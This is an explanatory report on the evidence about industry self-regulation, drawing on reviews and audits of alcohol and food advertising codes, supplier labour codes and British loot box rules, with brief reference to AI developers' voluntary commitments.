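# Does industry self-regulation work? Evidence from systematic reviews, and what it implies for AI developers' voluntary commitments

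## What industry self-regulation is and how its success is measured

Under industry self-regulation, firms or their trade body write the rules for the firms' conduct and usually police them too. Examples include age ratings on American video games, many limits on alcohol advertising, and the lion mark on British eggs. AI developers have made related promises, including a set of commitments to the White House in 2023. Researchers have done many studies of whether such arrangements work, mostly in food, alcohol, labour and the environment, but they have often measured something other than the harm the rules are meant to reduce.

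### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

*Marking Their Own Homework* (Bowen, 2017), a review of management theory, uses a definition of industry self-regulation from the 1980s, in which an industry-level organisation, rather than a government or a single firm, sets and enforces standards for the firms in the industry. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a report by the consumer-policy committee of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also includes schemes that firms run together with a government. Those schemes are better called co-regulation, in which industry writes or runs the rules and the state approves, supervises or enforces them. Under statutory regulation, the state itself makes the rules binding and punishes breaches.

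Video game ratings in the United States are an example of self-regulation. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, an industry body, rates games and apps to help parents decide what to buy. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, reviews how well the system works but does not assign ratings. Australian phone companies are co-regulated. Their trade association drafts the codes, and the law requires it to consult the public, consumer representatives and the competition authority before the communications regulator will register a code. Toy safety regulation in the United States is now statutory. The toy makers' association wrote the standard in 1976, and a federal agency later made it mandatory.

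Many schemes fall in between. *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives* (McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin, 2019), a literature review for the British government, sorts them on a scale that Bartle and Vass devised in 2005. In "tacit" schemes, at one end of the scale, public authorities have hardly any explicit role. "Facilitated" schemes have the state's encouragement or endorsement but no statutory backing. In "devolved" and "delegated" schemes, an industry body exercises powers that parliament or a public authority has given it. In "co-operative" schemes, the regulator and the industry jointly operate a statutory system.

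A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a firm to make. It belongs near the tacit end, or among the facilitated schemes if a government asked for it. A firm that formally joins a code or commitment is called a signatory.

### The case for and the case against

One argument for letting an industry write its own rules is that firms understand their products and processes better than officials do, which matters most in technical or fast-moving fields. Firms can also change a code without waiting for a legislature. Governments spend less, since the industry bears most of the cost of monitoring (and may pass it on to customers). A code can apply across countries whose governments have not agreed on common rules, as the International Chamber of Commerce's advertising code does for companies worldwide. The OECD adds that rights of free expression sometimes prevent a government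 from regulating advertisements at all. It also suggests that firms may comply more readily with rules they helped to write, a claim that auditors can test.

But self-regulating firms have a conflict of interest. Critics say they are marking their own homework, the phrase from which Bowen takes her title. An industry body may go easy on a member. Even if it treats every member strictly, its code may restrain a single company that cheats but allow a practice that profits the whole industry. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, a study of Canadian drug marketing, gives the example of statins, the cholesterol drugs. If the industry's code lets companies advertise statins for broader uses than the approved product information supports, every statin maker gains.

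Firms can also free ride by staying outside a scheme, avoiding its costs while still benefiting from the industry's better reputation and the absence of a law. From 1985, the Direct Marketing Association in the United States kept a list of people who did not want telephone sales calls. Only its members had to respect the list, and the association could punish only them. The government judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties.

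A voluntary code can also delay a law. When British pub tenants complained that the companies owning their pubs took advantage of them, ministers encouraged the companies to regulate themselves. The companies missed a deadline and did not take a second chance, and a statutory code followed in 2016. *How does the alcohol industry attempt to influence marketing regulations?*, a systematic review by Savell, Fooks and Gilmore (2015), found that alcohol producers oppose new law by stressing that the industry is responsible and that self-regulation works, while questioning whether statutory rules do. Of the 80 uses of political tactics it recorded, 14 involved developing or promoting a voluntary code, more than any other tactic. The count depends on which countries researchers happened to study, and four of the 14 come from a single paper on sub-Saharan Africa. The review does not show that the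 codes fail, since it was designed to classify arguments and tactics. But it gives a reason to discount an industry's assurance that its code works, because the assurance is useful to the industry whether or not it is true.

The OECD collected 23 cases of industry self-regulation, ranging from advertising codes and financial ombudsmen to a Japanese toy safety mark and a Danish code against spam. It used these cases and earlier work by consumer agencies to list conditions that favour success. A scheme is more likely to succeed in a market with few firms and similar products, where the firms have something to gain from good conduct. It also needs clear objectives, independent management, monitoring with published results, and strong sanctions. *Healthy people and healthy profits?*, a paper on industry and chronic disease, draws a stricter list from earlier reviews: no single party may dominate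 the scheme's governance, outsiders must evaluate it, firms must report publicly on their adherence, and a regulator or health body must oversee the scheme.

The OECD's conditions are sensible, but its cases can't prove them. Governments, businesses and other interested parties supplied the material, most of the cases were not independently evaluated, and most date from 2006 and 2007. The collection also deliberately leaves out failures. The report describes two elsewhere: the telephone list, and a set of codes for premium-rate phone services, where Congress eventually legislated against deceptive charges. Learning what separates success from failure would require a fair sample of both, with the same things measured in each.

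### Coverage, compliance, enforcement and effectiveness

Claims that a code "works" usually rest on one of four quantities, and people often offer one as if it were another.

Coverage is the share of the market, or of the risky activity, that signatories account for. For example, McEntaggart and colleagues report that about 85% of British eggs come from farms in the Lion scheme. The compliance rate is the share of examined firms, products or advertisements that meet a stated rule. Enforcement means detecting violations and imposing consequences. Effectiveness is the change in the harm that the rule is meant to reduce, compared with what would have happened without the rule.

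Suppose, as an invented example, that signatories hold 80% of a market, that half of them comply, and that the rule cuts harm by 30% wherever a firm follows it. Then total harm falls by

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12%.

The resulting fall in harm is modest, although each of the three numbers multiplied to produce it looks respectable. Enforcement is not a separate factor because it works through the compliance rate. If inspections and fines raised compliance from 50% to 90%, the fall in harm would grow to 21.6%.

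Even the 12% assumes that harm is proportional to market share, which is often untrue. If the firms that stayed out still hold 20% of the market but cause half of all the harm, the signatories account for only the other half, and the result falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 7.5%. If the signatories that ignore the rule also cause twice as much harm as those that follow it, the compliant firms account for only a third of the signatories' harm, and the result falls to 0.5 × ⅓ × 0.3, or 5%. In all three cases, the trade body could truthfully announce 80% coverage and 50% compliance. The result depends on the share of total harm that comes from firms that both sign and comply, and few schemes publish that share.

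Bad performers may also join a scheme for its good name without changing much, a pattern called adverse selection that researchers have examined in the chemical industry. This raises coverage but lowers the compliance rate, so coverage alone overstates the scheme's effect. Coverage can also understate a scheme's influence when outsiders follow the code without joining.

Enforcement needs to be measured separately, because a scheme can provide for penalties without imposing them. Of the 22 schemes whose features the OECD tabulates, 21 had enforcement provisions and 17 had sanctions, but the table doesn't show how often anyone used those powers. In *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Lund (2025) studied loot boxes, which are random rewards that players of video games buy with real money, in the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games. They tested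 whether companies followed three of the British industry's rules and, separately, whether anyone actively enforced them.

### What would have happened anyway

Effectiveness is the hardest of the four quantities to measure because it is defined by comparison with the same industry in the same years without the rule, which nobody can observe (the counterfactual problem).

The Lion mark, one of the success stories in McEntaggart and colleagues, shows how hard it is to tell how much of an improvement a scheme caused. Egg producers in the scheme must vaccinate their hens against salmonella and submit to independent audits. Salmonella fell, and in 2017 the Food Standards Agency told vulnerable people that they could safely eat these eggs runny or raw. Vaccination is a plausible cause, but the government and press had raised the alarm before the scheme began and people were buying fewer eggs, so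 producers had strong reasons to reduce salmonella even without the scheme. In the invented example, if complying firms would have cut their harm by 20% anyway, the code accounts for only 10 of the 30 percentage points, and its effect on the whole market drops from 12% to 4%.

Researchers have several ways to estimate what would have happened without self-regulation. They can compare harm before and after a code begins, but the result includes the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Comparing members with non-members over the same period avoids that problem, but careful firms may be the ones that join. A better design compares the change among members with the change among non-members, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups. It still misleads if firms join because they were about to improve anyway.

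Randomly assigning firms to a code would show whether the code works, but researchers can almost never do this. McEntaggart and colleagues found only one experimental study among roughly 100 sources, and it tested whether the threat of punishment improves self-regulation. Much of the remaining evidence came from asking firms about their motives, so it covers only the motives they were willing to state.

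The same review describes a case in which public disclosure got too much credit. Since 1986 American law has required industrial firms to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Firms' environmental performance improved, and many observers credited the publicity. In a detailed 2011 study, Kraft and colleagues found that the inventory had helped, but that the public took little interest in it. Its main users were regulators, who used it, for instance, to set enforcement priorities. Ordinary regulation and inspection had produced part of the improvement that others attributed to the inventory alone.

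Firms often write a code because a law is coming. The law may have passed without the code, so a code that works better than no rule at all could still be worse than the law it displaced. A study can make one of these comparisons without making the other.

*Healthy people and healthy profits?* quotes a group convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, which wrote of self-regulation and public-private partnerships that "there is no evidence of their effectiveness or safety". This could mean either that good studies found no benefit or that few studies were able to detect one.

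### What a review of studies can prove

Because single studies cover one code in one place, researchers pool them, and the method of pooling limits what the result can show.

A systematic review finds, selects and assesses all the research on a question using a method stated in advance, so that another team could repeat it. Savell and colleagues searched several databases with fixed search terms, looked for unpublished reports and wrote to experts. They identified 917 papers and discarded 670 based on title and abstract. They could not find eight, and of the 239 they read in full, 17 met the criteria. One author extracted the data, and another checked every included paper. This procedure guards against picking only the studies that suit a conclusion, but it can't improve the studies, and it misses research that its criteria exclude. This review included only papers in English and found none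 on South America.

A scoping review maps what research exists, usually without grading its quality or combining its results. *Use of private regulatory measures to create healthy food retail environments* screened 17,694 articles and kept 35. Of these, 34 reported on how a measure was put into practice, 15 on monitoring and only two on enforcement. Scoping reviews are good at exposing such gaps in the research, but enforcement may well have happened in some of the other 33 cases without being reported. *Legal and regulatory instruments for NCD prevention*, a scoping review on non-communicable diseases such as cancer and diabetes, shows where the evidence on self-regulation is concentrated. Of 27 evaluated instruments, 17 concerned food, nine alcohol and one tobacco.

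A meta-analysis statistically pools the results of several studies. The analyst converts each result to a common scale, the effect size, and averages them, giving more weight to precise studies. In the simplest version, each study's weight is one divided by the variance of its estimate, so a study with a quarter of the variance counts four times as much. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. Among strategies used singly, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and even that result varied with the type of study and effect size. Of the three, only a meta-analysis gives an average effect size. If most of the underlying studies share a flaw, for example that careful firms chose to join, the average will have the same flaw and its apparent precision will be misleading.

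Maman and Feldman started a general systematic review of self-regulation, which would be very useful here, but searches found no published version. Their abstract for a political science conference, *Self-Regulatory Efficiancy* [sic], gives aims but no results. They planned to review a decade of scholarship on what makes self-regulation effective. They had not defined success beforehand, but expected compliance to be part of it. Two later papers address related questions but are not that review. Maman, Tyler and Feldman (2025), in *Polarization and Voluntary Compliance*, used international survey data to argue that ideological extremity undermines the cooperation on which self-regulation depends. Feldman (2026), in *Can Corporations Be Trusted?*, proposes conditions under which regulators can rely on companies without coercing them.

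For digital products, the closest systematic review is *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024), which covers what scholars have written about regulating interface designs that manipulate users. It does not measure how many firms comply with rules. Compliance figures for games and apps come from individual audits such as Xiao and Lund's.

Searches up to October 2026 found no systematic review that measures compliance with AI self-regulation. Some studies score companies on what they have made public. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded 16 companies on eight commitments and describes itself as the first comprehensive analysis of its kind.

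## How often firms keep voluntary codes on food, alcohol and factory labour

Three systematic reviews have collected evidence on how well firms keep voluntary codes on alcohol advertising, food advertising to children, and working conditions in suppliers' factories. Compliance rates in individual studies range from 0% to 100%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between firms and media, but much of it comes from differences in how codes define a violation and which advertisements or factories were checked.

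### Alcohol advertising

Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017), in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing*, searched four academic databases for studies of what alcohol advertisements contain and who sees them. They included only English-language publications, from any date, and added reports from government agencies, research centres and campaign groups. Of the 96 publications they kept, 19 compared advertisements with a specific code, 25 analysed content without reference to a code, and 57 dealt with exposure (a few did more than one).

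In alcohol codes, content rules restrict what an advertisement may show, for example by forbidding any link between drinking and social or sexual success. Exposure rules restrict where advertisements may appear, typically by barring them wherever more than 30% of the audience is underage.

Checking a content rule takes human judgement. Researchers ask a group of raters to judge each advertisement against each guideline in the code. In the Delphi method, which Noel and colleagues favour, raters first judge separately, then see the group's answers and judge again, so that the group moves towards a consensus. The researchers must also decide how many raters have to see a violation before it counts. If three raters in ten object to a commercial, it passes under majority rule but fails if one objection is enough. In 2008 Babor and colleagues calculated violation rates for American advertisements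 in different ways and got results between 60% and 100%.

The number of guidelines matters too, if a study counts every advertisement that breaks at least one. A Brazilian advertising code has 17. Suppose, as an invented example, that for each guideline raters wrongly see a breach in 5% of compliant advertisements, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a fully compliant advertisement gets at least one false mark is then

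1 − 0.95¹⁷ = 0.58, or 58%.

In practice, raters' errors probably cluster on a few borderline advertisements, which would lower the figure. But small errors can still add up to a high violation rate, so researchers need to check how well their raters agree. Only 27% of the 44 publications on content reported a measure of agreement, and only a quarter used a validated rating instrument.

Seventeen studies calculated a violation rate. Twelve of them used a random sample of advertisements or every one in the chosen medium and period, and they found the following ranges.

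| Medium | Share of advertisements that broke a code |
|---|---|
| Television | 12.3% to 86% |
| Magazines | 0% to 52% |
| Digital content (one study) | 74.1% |
| Whole marketing campaigns (one study) | 100% |

The 100% figure is a weak guide to compliance because Farrell and Gordon (2012) applied the code of the Portman Group, a British industry body, to campaigns in six African and Asian countries, where the advertisers may never have agreed to it. American magazines had the lowest violation rates, with violations in 0%, about 2% and about 4% of advertisements in three studies. But even when two teams checked magazine advertisements against the same Australian code, one found violations in 4.2% of them and the other in 52%. Noel and colleagues did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies' methods differed too much for an average to be meaningful.

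The other five studies started from advertisements that researchers already suspected of breaking a code. The review's text gives a violation rate of 100% for all five, although its table has results as low as 60% in one and 78% in another. Such samples show that advertisements that break the codes get published, but they can't be used to estimate how common those advertisements are. Critics of this research are right to discount these five studies, but most of the television results from the other twelve still put the violation rate above a third.

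Critics can also object that many of the researchers want legislation. Noel and colleagues call for major changes to the current system or for statutory rules. Noel or Babor was an author of five of the 19 code studies, and Alcohol Research UK and the Institute of Alcohol Studies gave money for the journal supplement in which the review appeared. Fifteen of the 19 studies concluded that self-regulation was ineffective, and none concluded that it was effective. Rating an advertisement takes judgement, so a preference for legislation could well lead researchers to count more violations.

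It doesn't seem to have done so everywhere. David Jernigan has documented young people's heavy exposure to alcohol advertising in several studies, but he also co-wrote the two studies that found violations in only 2% and 4% of American magazine advertisements. The measured violation rates are probably more trustworthy than the verdicts on whether codes work, because a researcher can find few violations and still call a code ineffective for permitting too much.

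### How a code's wording decides what counts as a violation

Rules meant to protect minors often forbid content that appeals "primarily" to people below the drinking age. An advertiser can comply while using a cartoon animal that amuses adults as much as children, because it doesn't appeal primarily to children. Raters who ask whether children like the cartoon will record a violation even though the company's lawyers, reading the same rule, find none.

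Alcohol codes in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States all leave room for dispute about whether an advertisement breaks them. Winpenny and colleagues (2012) could not calculate an exact violation rate for television advertisements in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands because the rules were too vague. Zwarun and Farrar (2005) found that 75% of American alcohol commercials shown during televised sport fell short of what the industry's guidelines were intended to achieve. In 11% of the commercials, it was unclear whether people were drinking before a hazardous activity, so a company could deny breaking the rule.

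In Brazil, Vendrame and colleagues (2010) studied beer commercials that appealed to teenagers and found that all of them broke the industry's code, often by presenting beer as suitable for minors. An advertiser might answer that it never aimed the commercials at minors, but that defence works only if reviewers judge the advertiser's intent rather than what teenagers perceive. Noel and colleagues argue for judging what viewers perceive, since any harm probably comes through that perception. They would have public health professionals and members of vulnerable groups judge the advertisements, instead of relying on legal definitions. A company could reasonably reply that it never agreed to that standard, so part of the measured violation rate comes from disagreement over what the rule ought to mean.

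Exposure rules leave less to interpretation, but firms can obey them while large numbers of children still see the advertisements. Suppose a rule limits the under-age share of a programme's audience to 30%. A commercial shown to ten million viewers, 29% of them under age, would comply and reach 2.9 million young people. One shown to 100,000 viewers, 31% of them under age, would break the rule but reach only 31,000.

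Ross and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in real viewing figures. They estimated that young Americans saw alcohol advertisements on television 131.5 billion times between 2005 and 2012, and that 15.2 billion of those viewings were of advertisements that broke the limit on the under-age share of the audience. The other 88% were of advertisements that followed the rule, so perfect compliance would have reduced young people's exposure by about 12% at most. Noel and colleagues suggest lowering the American limit to about 15%, roughly the under-age share of the population aged 12 and over.

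The industry's international principles have a similar gap for outdoor advertising, because they set no minimum distance between an alcohol advertisement and a school. A billboard next to a school complies if fewer than 30% of the people living in the area are underage.

The more recent *Rapid review of evidence about alcohol marketing and advertising* (Public Health Scotland, 2025) covered 65 publications from 2017 onwards and concluded that voluntary self-regulation fails to protect vulnerable groups. It based that conclusion on Noel and colleagues and one other review, by Burton and colleagues, and gave no new violation rates. It was also quicker and less exhaustive than a systematic review, and it left out research that dealt only with television or social media because the Scottish government has no power to regulate them. The best compliance figures for alcohol codes are therefore about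 ten years old, and there is least evidence on digital marketing, which has probably changed most since then.

Public Health Scotland also describes loopholes in laws. New Zealand restricts where supermarkets may display alcohol. McBride-Henry and colleagues audited nine stores and found good technical compliance, but the stores exploited vague boundaries between restricted and unrestricted areas, and customers still saw a great deal of alcohol marketing. French law bans alcohol advertising on television and through sports sponsorship, yet Murray and colleagues counted 144 promotions of a beer brand in two matches of the 2016 European football championship in France. The brewer used familiar phrases and colours instead of the brand name. Vague or narrow wording therefore weakens laws as well as voluntary codes, though a trade body has less reason to fix it when all its members gain from it,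 as with statin advertising.

### Food advertising to children

Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein reviewed studies of how much advertising for less healthy food children saw after governments and companies introduced new codes. According to *The Impact of Initiatives to Limit the Advertising of Food*, Corporations and Health's summary of their review, industry-sponsored reports found remarkably high adherence to voluntary codes, but peer-reviewed papers found that children in several countries still saw a lot of advertising for unhealthy food.

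Both findings can be true, because adherence to a code and exposure to advertising are different quantities. Suppose a child sees 1,000 advertisements for unhealthy food in a year. Companies outside the code placed 300 of them. Signatories placed 500 during family programmes, which the code does not cover, and the other 200 during children's programmes. Of those 200, ten break the code and 190 promote products that pass its nutrition test, though a public health researcher would call them unhealthy. An auditor who checks the 200 will correctly report 95% compliance. If signatories complied fully, the child would still see 990 advertisements for unhealthy food.

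These numbers are invented, but researchers have documented narrow definitions of this kind. *Food Advertising and Prevention of Childhood Obesity in Spain* analysed the advertisements that Spanish children saw most from 2016 to 2018. Most of the companies behind them supported the industry's code, PAOS. The code did not consider a product's nutritional value, so a company could promote sugary food to children and still keep its promise. Laws as well as codes can define children's viewing time just as narrowly. *Compliance with children’s television food advertising regulations in Australia* explains that the mandatory Australian standards applied only during certain periods, which broadcasters chose from within hours set by the regulator, so the standards did not protect children who watched at other times.

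Companies outside the codes are a less convincing explanation for unhealthy food advertising. *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*, published in 2022, describes several studies in which signatories accounted for much of it. In Australia, signatories of an industry initiative placed more of the unhealthy food advertisements on the main free television channels than non-signatories did. Studies of the European Union's industry pledge and Mexico's self-regulatory scheme found a similar pattern. In the United States, children saw more food advertisements on children's television from companies in the main voluntary scheme, the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative, than from companies outside it.

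These comparisons come from eleven studies that the reviewers set apart because the results leaned against the policies, so they are not a fair sample of all the research. Signatories also tend to be large companies that advertise a lot, so they can cut back and still place more advertisements than their smaller rivals. The studies therefore don't show that joining a code makes a company behave worse, only that much of the advertising would remain even if all the other companies joined.

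Funding is the remaining possible explanation, but the food evidence can't isolate its effect. The industry-sponsored reports measured adherence and the independent papers measured exposure, so a difference in results could come from either the sponsor or the choice of measure. A fair test would have an industry-funded team and an independent team check the same rule.

The evidence on alcohol comes closer to such a test. The Federal Trade Commission, using data from the alcohol industry, reported in 2008 that 93.9% of television advertisements met the 30% limit, so 6.1% breached it. The Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, a research centre, found that between 6.1% and 12.5% breached it in the years 2001 to 2009. The commission's figure matches the bottom of the centre's range, even though the commission relied on companies' data and the centre did not. Jernigan and colleagues (2013) found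 a much higher share, 23.7%, but they studied the 25 largest American markets in 2010, whereas the commission's later figure of 5.4% (94.6% compliance) covered national broadcasts. The choice of sample seems to explain more of the gap than the source of the data. Sponsors may still influence the result by shaping which question is studied.

Children's exposure to food advertising on American television has fallen steeply since the studies in Galbraith-Emami and Lobstein's review. *Trends in Children’s Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television* (Powell, Leider and colleagues, 2024) found that children aged 2 to 11 saw about 78% fewer food advertisements in 2022 than in 2013. The voluntary initiative changed its rules during that period. Children still saw more than 1,000 food advertisements a year, mostly for unhealthy products. Some or all of the fall may be due to children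 moving to other screens rather than to the code. In New Zealand, *Impact of a voluntary industry code for advertising food to children* (Shen, Mackay and colleagues, 2022) compared television before and after a 2017 change to the advertising code and found that the number of young viewers had dropped between 2015 and 2018.

### Supplier codes and the gap between paper and practice

A supplier code of conduct is a set of labour standards, and often environmental ones, that a multinational company writes for the factories it buys from. The factories usually have to make the changes to working conditions, but the company sets the prices and deadlines that can make the code hard to keep.

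*The portrayal of effectiveness of supplier codes of conduct* (Vandenbroucke, 2023) reviews 33 empirical studies, all of them on developing countries and several based on the same data. Vandenbroucke searched for peer-reviewed papers in English that combined terms for suppliers, for codes and for compliance or effect. She screened the 1,953 results alone.

Sixteen of the studies used factory audit reports, and 25 used interviews or surveys (many used both). Managers can hide violations on the day of an audit, so rising scores may mean only that a factory has learned what auditors look for. Workers may protect their employer in an interview because they fear retaliation or hope for a reward. To avoid this, Egels-Zandén interviewed workers at Chinese toy factories without warning, outside the factory and after working hours.

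Vandenbroucke gives no overall compliance rate, because the studies measured too many different things. Ten found little or no improvement in labour conditions. Five judged the codes effective, with reservations, and most of the rest found that the effect depended on circumstances. Two of the studies found that codes had made some conditions worse. The results were best for health and safety, where eight studies found an improvement. No study found that codes had strengthened workers' freedom to form unions and bargain collectively.

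An auditor can see a blocked fire exit, and a manager can clear it in an afternoon. Intimidation of union members is harder for an auditor to detect, and ending it would change who holds power in the factory. National law also limits what a code can do. A supplier in China can't offer its workers independent collective bargaining if the state forbids it.

Organisation theorists call it decoupling when a firm adopts a policy on paper but does not carry it out. Vandenbroucke extends the idea to three points at which a supplier code can fail. First, the code may be too vague or too limited to produce decent conditions. Second, the buying company may do nothing to carry out an adequate code, for example by never checking its suppliers or by refusing to share the cost. Third, the company may check its suppliers diligently without improving working conditions, because the checks measure the wrong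 things or suppliers cheat.

The last of these failures is the hardest to detect from outside, because the company can point to real spending and audits. A factory that fears losing its contract has a strong reason to falsify records, and everyone involved can end up aiming for a good audit score instead of good conditions. Nike audited its suppliers thoroughly for years, yet Locke and colleagues found that about 80% of them had not improved their compliance, and some had got worse.

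The gap between what a code requires and what suppliers do can shrink. Egels-Zandén studied nine Chinese suppliers of three Swedish toy retailers in 2004 and found little or no real improvement. Five years later, conditions at the same suppliers had improved. He linked the change to more frequent audits, closer and more trusting relations with the buyers, and outside factors. Locke and Romis compared two Mexican factories that supplied Nike, and found that the one with more visits from Nike's staff and more open communication complied better.

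Money also affects whether firms keep their codes. Mattel, the toy company, shared the cost of improvements with its suppliers, and conditions in their factories improved drastically at first. After about three years its commitment began to fade, because it was spending far more on compliance than its competitors were. This is the free-rider problem again, but here the firm bearing the extra cost had a working scheme and let it weaken. In many buying companies, the staff who check labour conditions also have less influence over where orders go than the staff who negotiate prices, so a factory can fail on labour conditions and still keep its contract.

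Factories also tend to comply better when they face pressure from outside the supply chain. Bird and colleagues found that factories with a union improved their audit scores 20% faster than factories without one. Toffel and colleagues analysed 44,383 audits in 47 countries and found higher compliance where governments had ratified more international labour conventions, protected workers by law and allowed a free press. Auditors do better when they are properly trained, or when a public body or independent organisation supervises them.

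Most of these findings are correlations, and many rely on audit scores, which suppliers can manipulate. Well-run factories may attract both unions and loyal buyers, in which case neither caused the improvement. The counterfactual problem also applies to the results on national law, since a factory may pay the minimum wage only because a government inspector checks its books. Vandenbroucke therefore separates conditions that raise compliance whether or not a code exists, such as strong labour law, from those that help the code itself work, such as a long and cooperative relationship between buyer and supplier. She concludes that supplier codes are not enough without public regulation.

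## How often games and apps follow their industry's own rules

The evidence on games and apps comes from single audits, not systematic reviews. Typically, one team lists products that are popular on a given date and checks each against a rule. These rules are easier to test than alcohol codes because most require something that is either present or absent, such as a sentence on a store page. But Leon Xiao, who studies video game policy and has filed complaints against games companies, wrote or co-wrote every loot box audit described here. Compliance in those audits ranged from 0% to 95.6%.

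### What the British games industry promised

The random reward in a loot box might be a common costume or a very rare weapon. Players often buy an in-game currency, such as gems, with real money and then spend it on loot boxes. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) mentions rewards with a 1 in 125,000 chance of appearing in a loot box that costs £2.50. If those odds stayed fixed, players would spend an average of £312,500 (125,000 × £2.50) to get one such reward.

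Loot boxes resemble gambling, and many of the games that sell them are open to children. In 2022 the British government found an association between loot boxes and gambling harm, but had not established that one caused the other. It decided not to legislate immediately, and its culture department, DCMS, instead asked the industry to improve its protections and said it would consider a law if they did not get better.

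Ukie, the UK games industry's trade body, published 11 principles on loot boxes in July 2023. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *UK games industry agrees to restrict access to loot boxes for under-18s*, companies would provide controls to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent, and pay for a campaign to teach parents about the controls. They would also tell customers before they buy a game that it contains loot boxes, publish the odds, and be lenient in refunding purchases that children made without permission. On Bartle and Vass's scale, this is a "facilitated" scheme.

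Companies had a year to comply, until 18 July 2024. Two of the promises repeated existing requirements. Apple had required games in its App Store to disclose loot box odds since at least 2019, and according to guidance from 2021, British advertising rules already required companies to disclose that a game contained loot boxes.

### An audit before and after the deadline

Xiao and Lund tested whether games followed the principles on parental consent, disclosing loot boxes and disclosing odds. They left out promises that an outsider can't easily measure, such as supporting research. They sampled the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July 2024.

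The researchers played each game for an hour, going to its shop as soon as they could, and noted every loot box they found. If a game asked for their age, they claimed to be 17. They then checked whether the game's App Store page mentioned loot boxes and whether the game itself gave the odds for each one. Because an hour is too short to find every loot box, they left games in which they found none out of the compliance rate, so that a game would not count as compliant just because its loot boxes appeared late.

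They also preregistered the study, publishing their method and standards before they had the results. They would call compliance of 95% or more satisfactory and anything below 80% inadequate. Xiao based these thresholds on his own view of what the public would accept, but he could not change them afterwards. He invited DCMS and Ukie to propose their own thresholds, and both declined. Ukie objected that the one-year grace period had not ended and that the test of parental consent ignored the controls built into phones.

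Loot boxes appeared in 83 games in the first sample and 81 in the second. The compliance rates among those games were as follows.

| Test | January sample | July sample |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a parent's consent to loot box purchases | 0% (at most 9.8%) | 0% (at most 12.5%) |
| Discloses loot boxes on its App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Discloses the odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
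| Discloses the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The higher figures for parental consent depend on how you count games that turn away anyone who says they are under 18. Ten games with loot boxes did so in the July sample. Xiao and Lund prefer to exclude them, because a 17-year-old who gives their real age can't reach the loot boxes at all. Excluding them gives a compliance rate of 0%, while counting all ten as compliant gives 12.5%. Most of these barriers were weak. *Coin Master* asked players to confirm that they were old enough, but "confirm" was the only button. In the January sample, *Toy Blast* let players who entered an age below the limit try again immediately.

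The researchers had stopped before paying in the July checks, and they later realised that a game might ask for a parent's consent only when a player spent gems on a loot box. They went back and made real purchases in nearly all the games. No game asked for a parent's consent to the loot box. *Roblox* asked for a parent's agreement the first time a player bought its currency, but it did not check that a parent had agreed.

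The share of games that disclosed their loot boxes more than doubled between the samples, but every disclosure was in the part of the game's description that customers see only after tapping "more". Earlier attention from researchers may explain some of the rise. In the July sample, 19 of the 68 games previously studied by academics disclosed their loot boxes, compared with none of the other 13. The second group is small, and the two groups hardly differed in how often they disclosed odds, but compliance among less scrutinised games could well be lower than the headline figure.

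The measured rate of compliance with odds disclosure depends heavily on what counts as compliance. A game that discloses the odds for nine of its ten loot boxes passes the looser test but fails the stricter one, which follows Ukie's principle and covers all loot boxes. Ukie defined loot boxes so broadly that the rule covers some minor features, such as a paid game world in *Minecraft* where defeated enemies drop random rewards. Companies could fairly say that some of their failures concern purchases that few players would call loot boxes.

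The apparent fall from 13.3% to 8.6% is also less meaningful than it seems, because it is a change from 11 games to seven, and the researchers think they had missed an undisclosed loot box in at least one of the games they first passed.

A disclosure could satisfy Ukie's rule and still be hard to use. For example, Electronic Arts gave the chance of some rewards in its football app as "<1%", which the researchers accepted. But they rejected *Guns of Glory*, which described the chances for one loot box in words such as "Very Low Chance".

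### What happened to games that broke the rules

On 25 June 2024 Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and DCMS a list of the games that did not disclose their loot boxes or the odds. They attached evidence, including screenshots, and asked for enforcement. Ukie did not reply. Five weeks later DCMS told Xiao that Ukie had received the list and, as the department understood it, had contacted the app stores.

Of the 83 games with loot boxes in the January sample, 81 had broken at least one of the two disclosure rules. All 81 were still on sale after the July deadline. When the researchers checked again, 11 of the 72 games that had not disclosed their loot boxes now did so, but none of the 70 games with missing odds had supplied them all. None of the games that had broken a rule now followed both. The totals of 72 and 70 exclude three games in which the researchers could no longer find loot boxes.

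Some companies had only weeks between the list and the second check, but both rules had applied to them before Ukie wrote its principles. At least some of the 11 improvements followed complaints that Xiao had made to advertising regulators in other countries, including Ireland and the Netherlands, so Ukie doesn't deserve credit for all of them.

Ignorance of the rules can't explain all the failures, because several of the companies had helped to write them as members of the government's working group. Of these members, Activision Blizzard King did not disclose loot boxes on the App Store page for *Call of Duty: Mobile*, and Electronic Arts and Take-Two each left out the odds for some loot boxes. The only two games that followed both disclosure rules throughout also came from members, Electronic Arts and Hutch Games. The Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's own regulator,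 had already censured both companies for failing to disclose loot boxes.

Ukie had warned in 2023 that companies could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores, but it had no power to impose either. Apple could remove a game for hiding its odds, because its own rules require games to disclose them. No store rule required parental consent for loot boxes, so nobody could punish companies for breaking that promise, the most important of the new ones. Apple also has a reason to be lenient. According to Xiao and colleagues, it takes 15% to 30% of every loot box sale, so it would lose money by removing a popular game.

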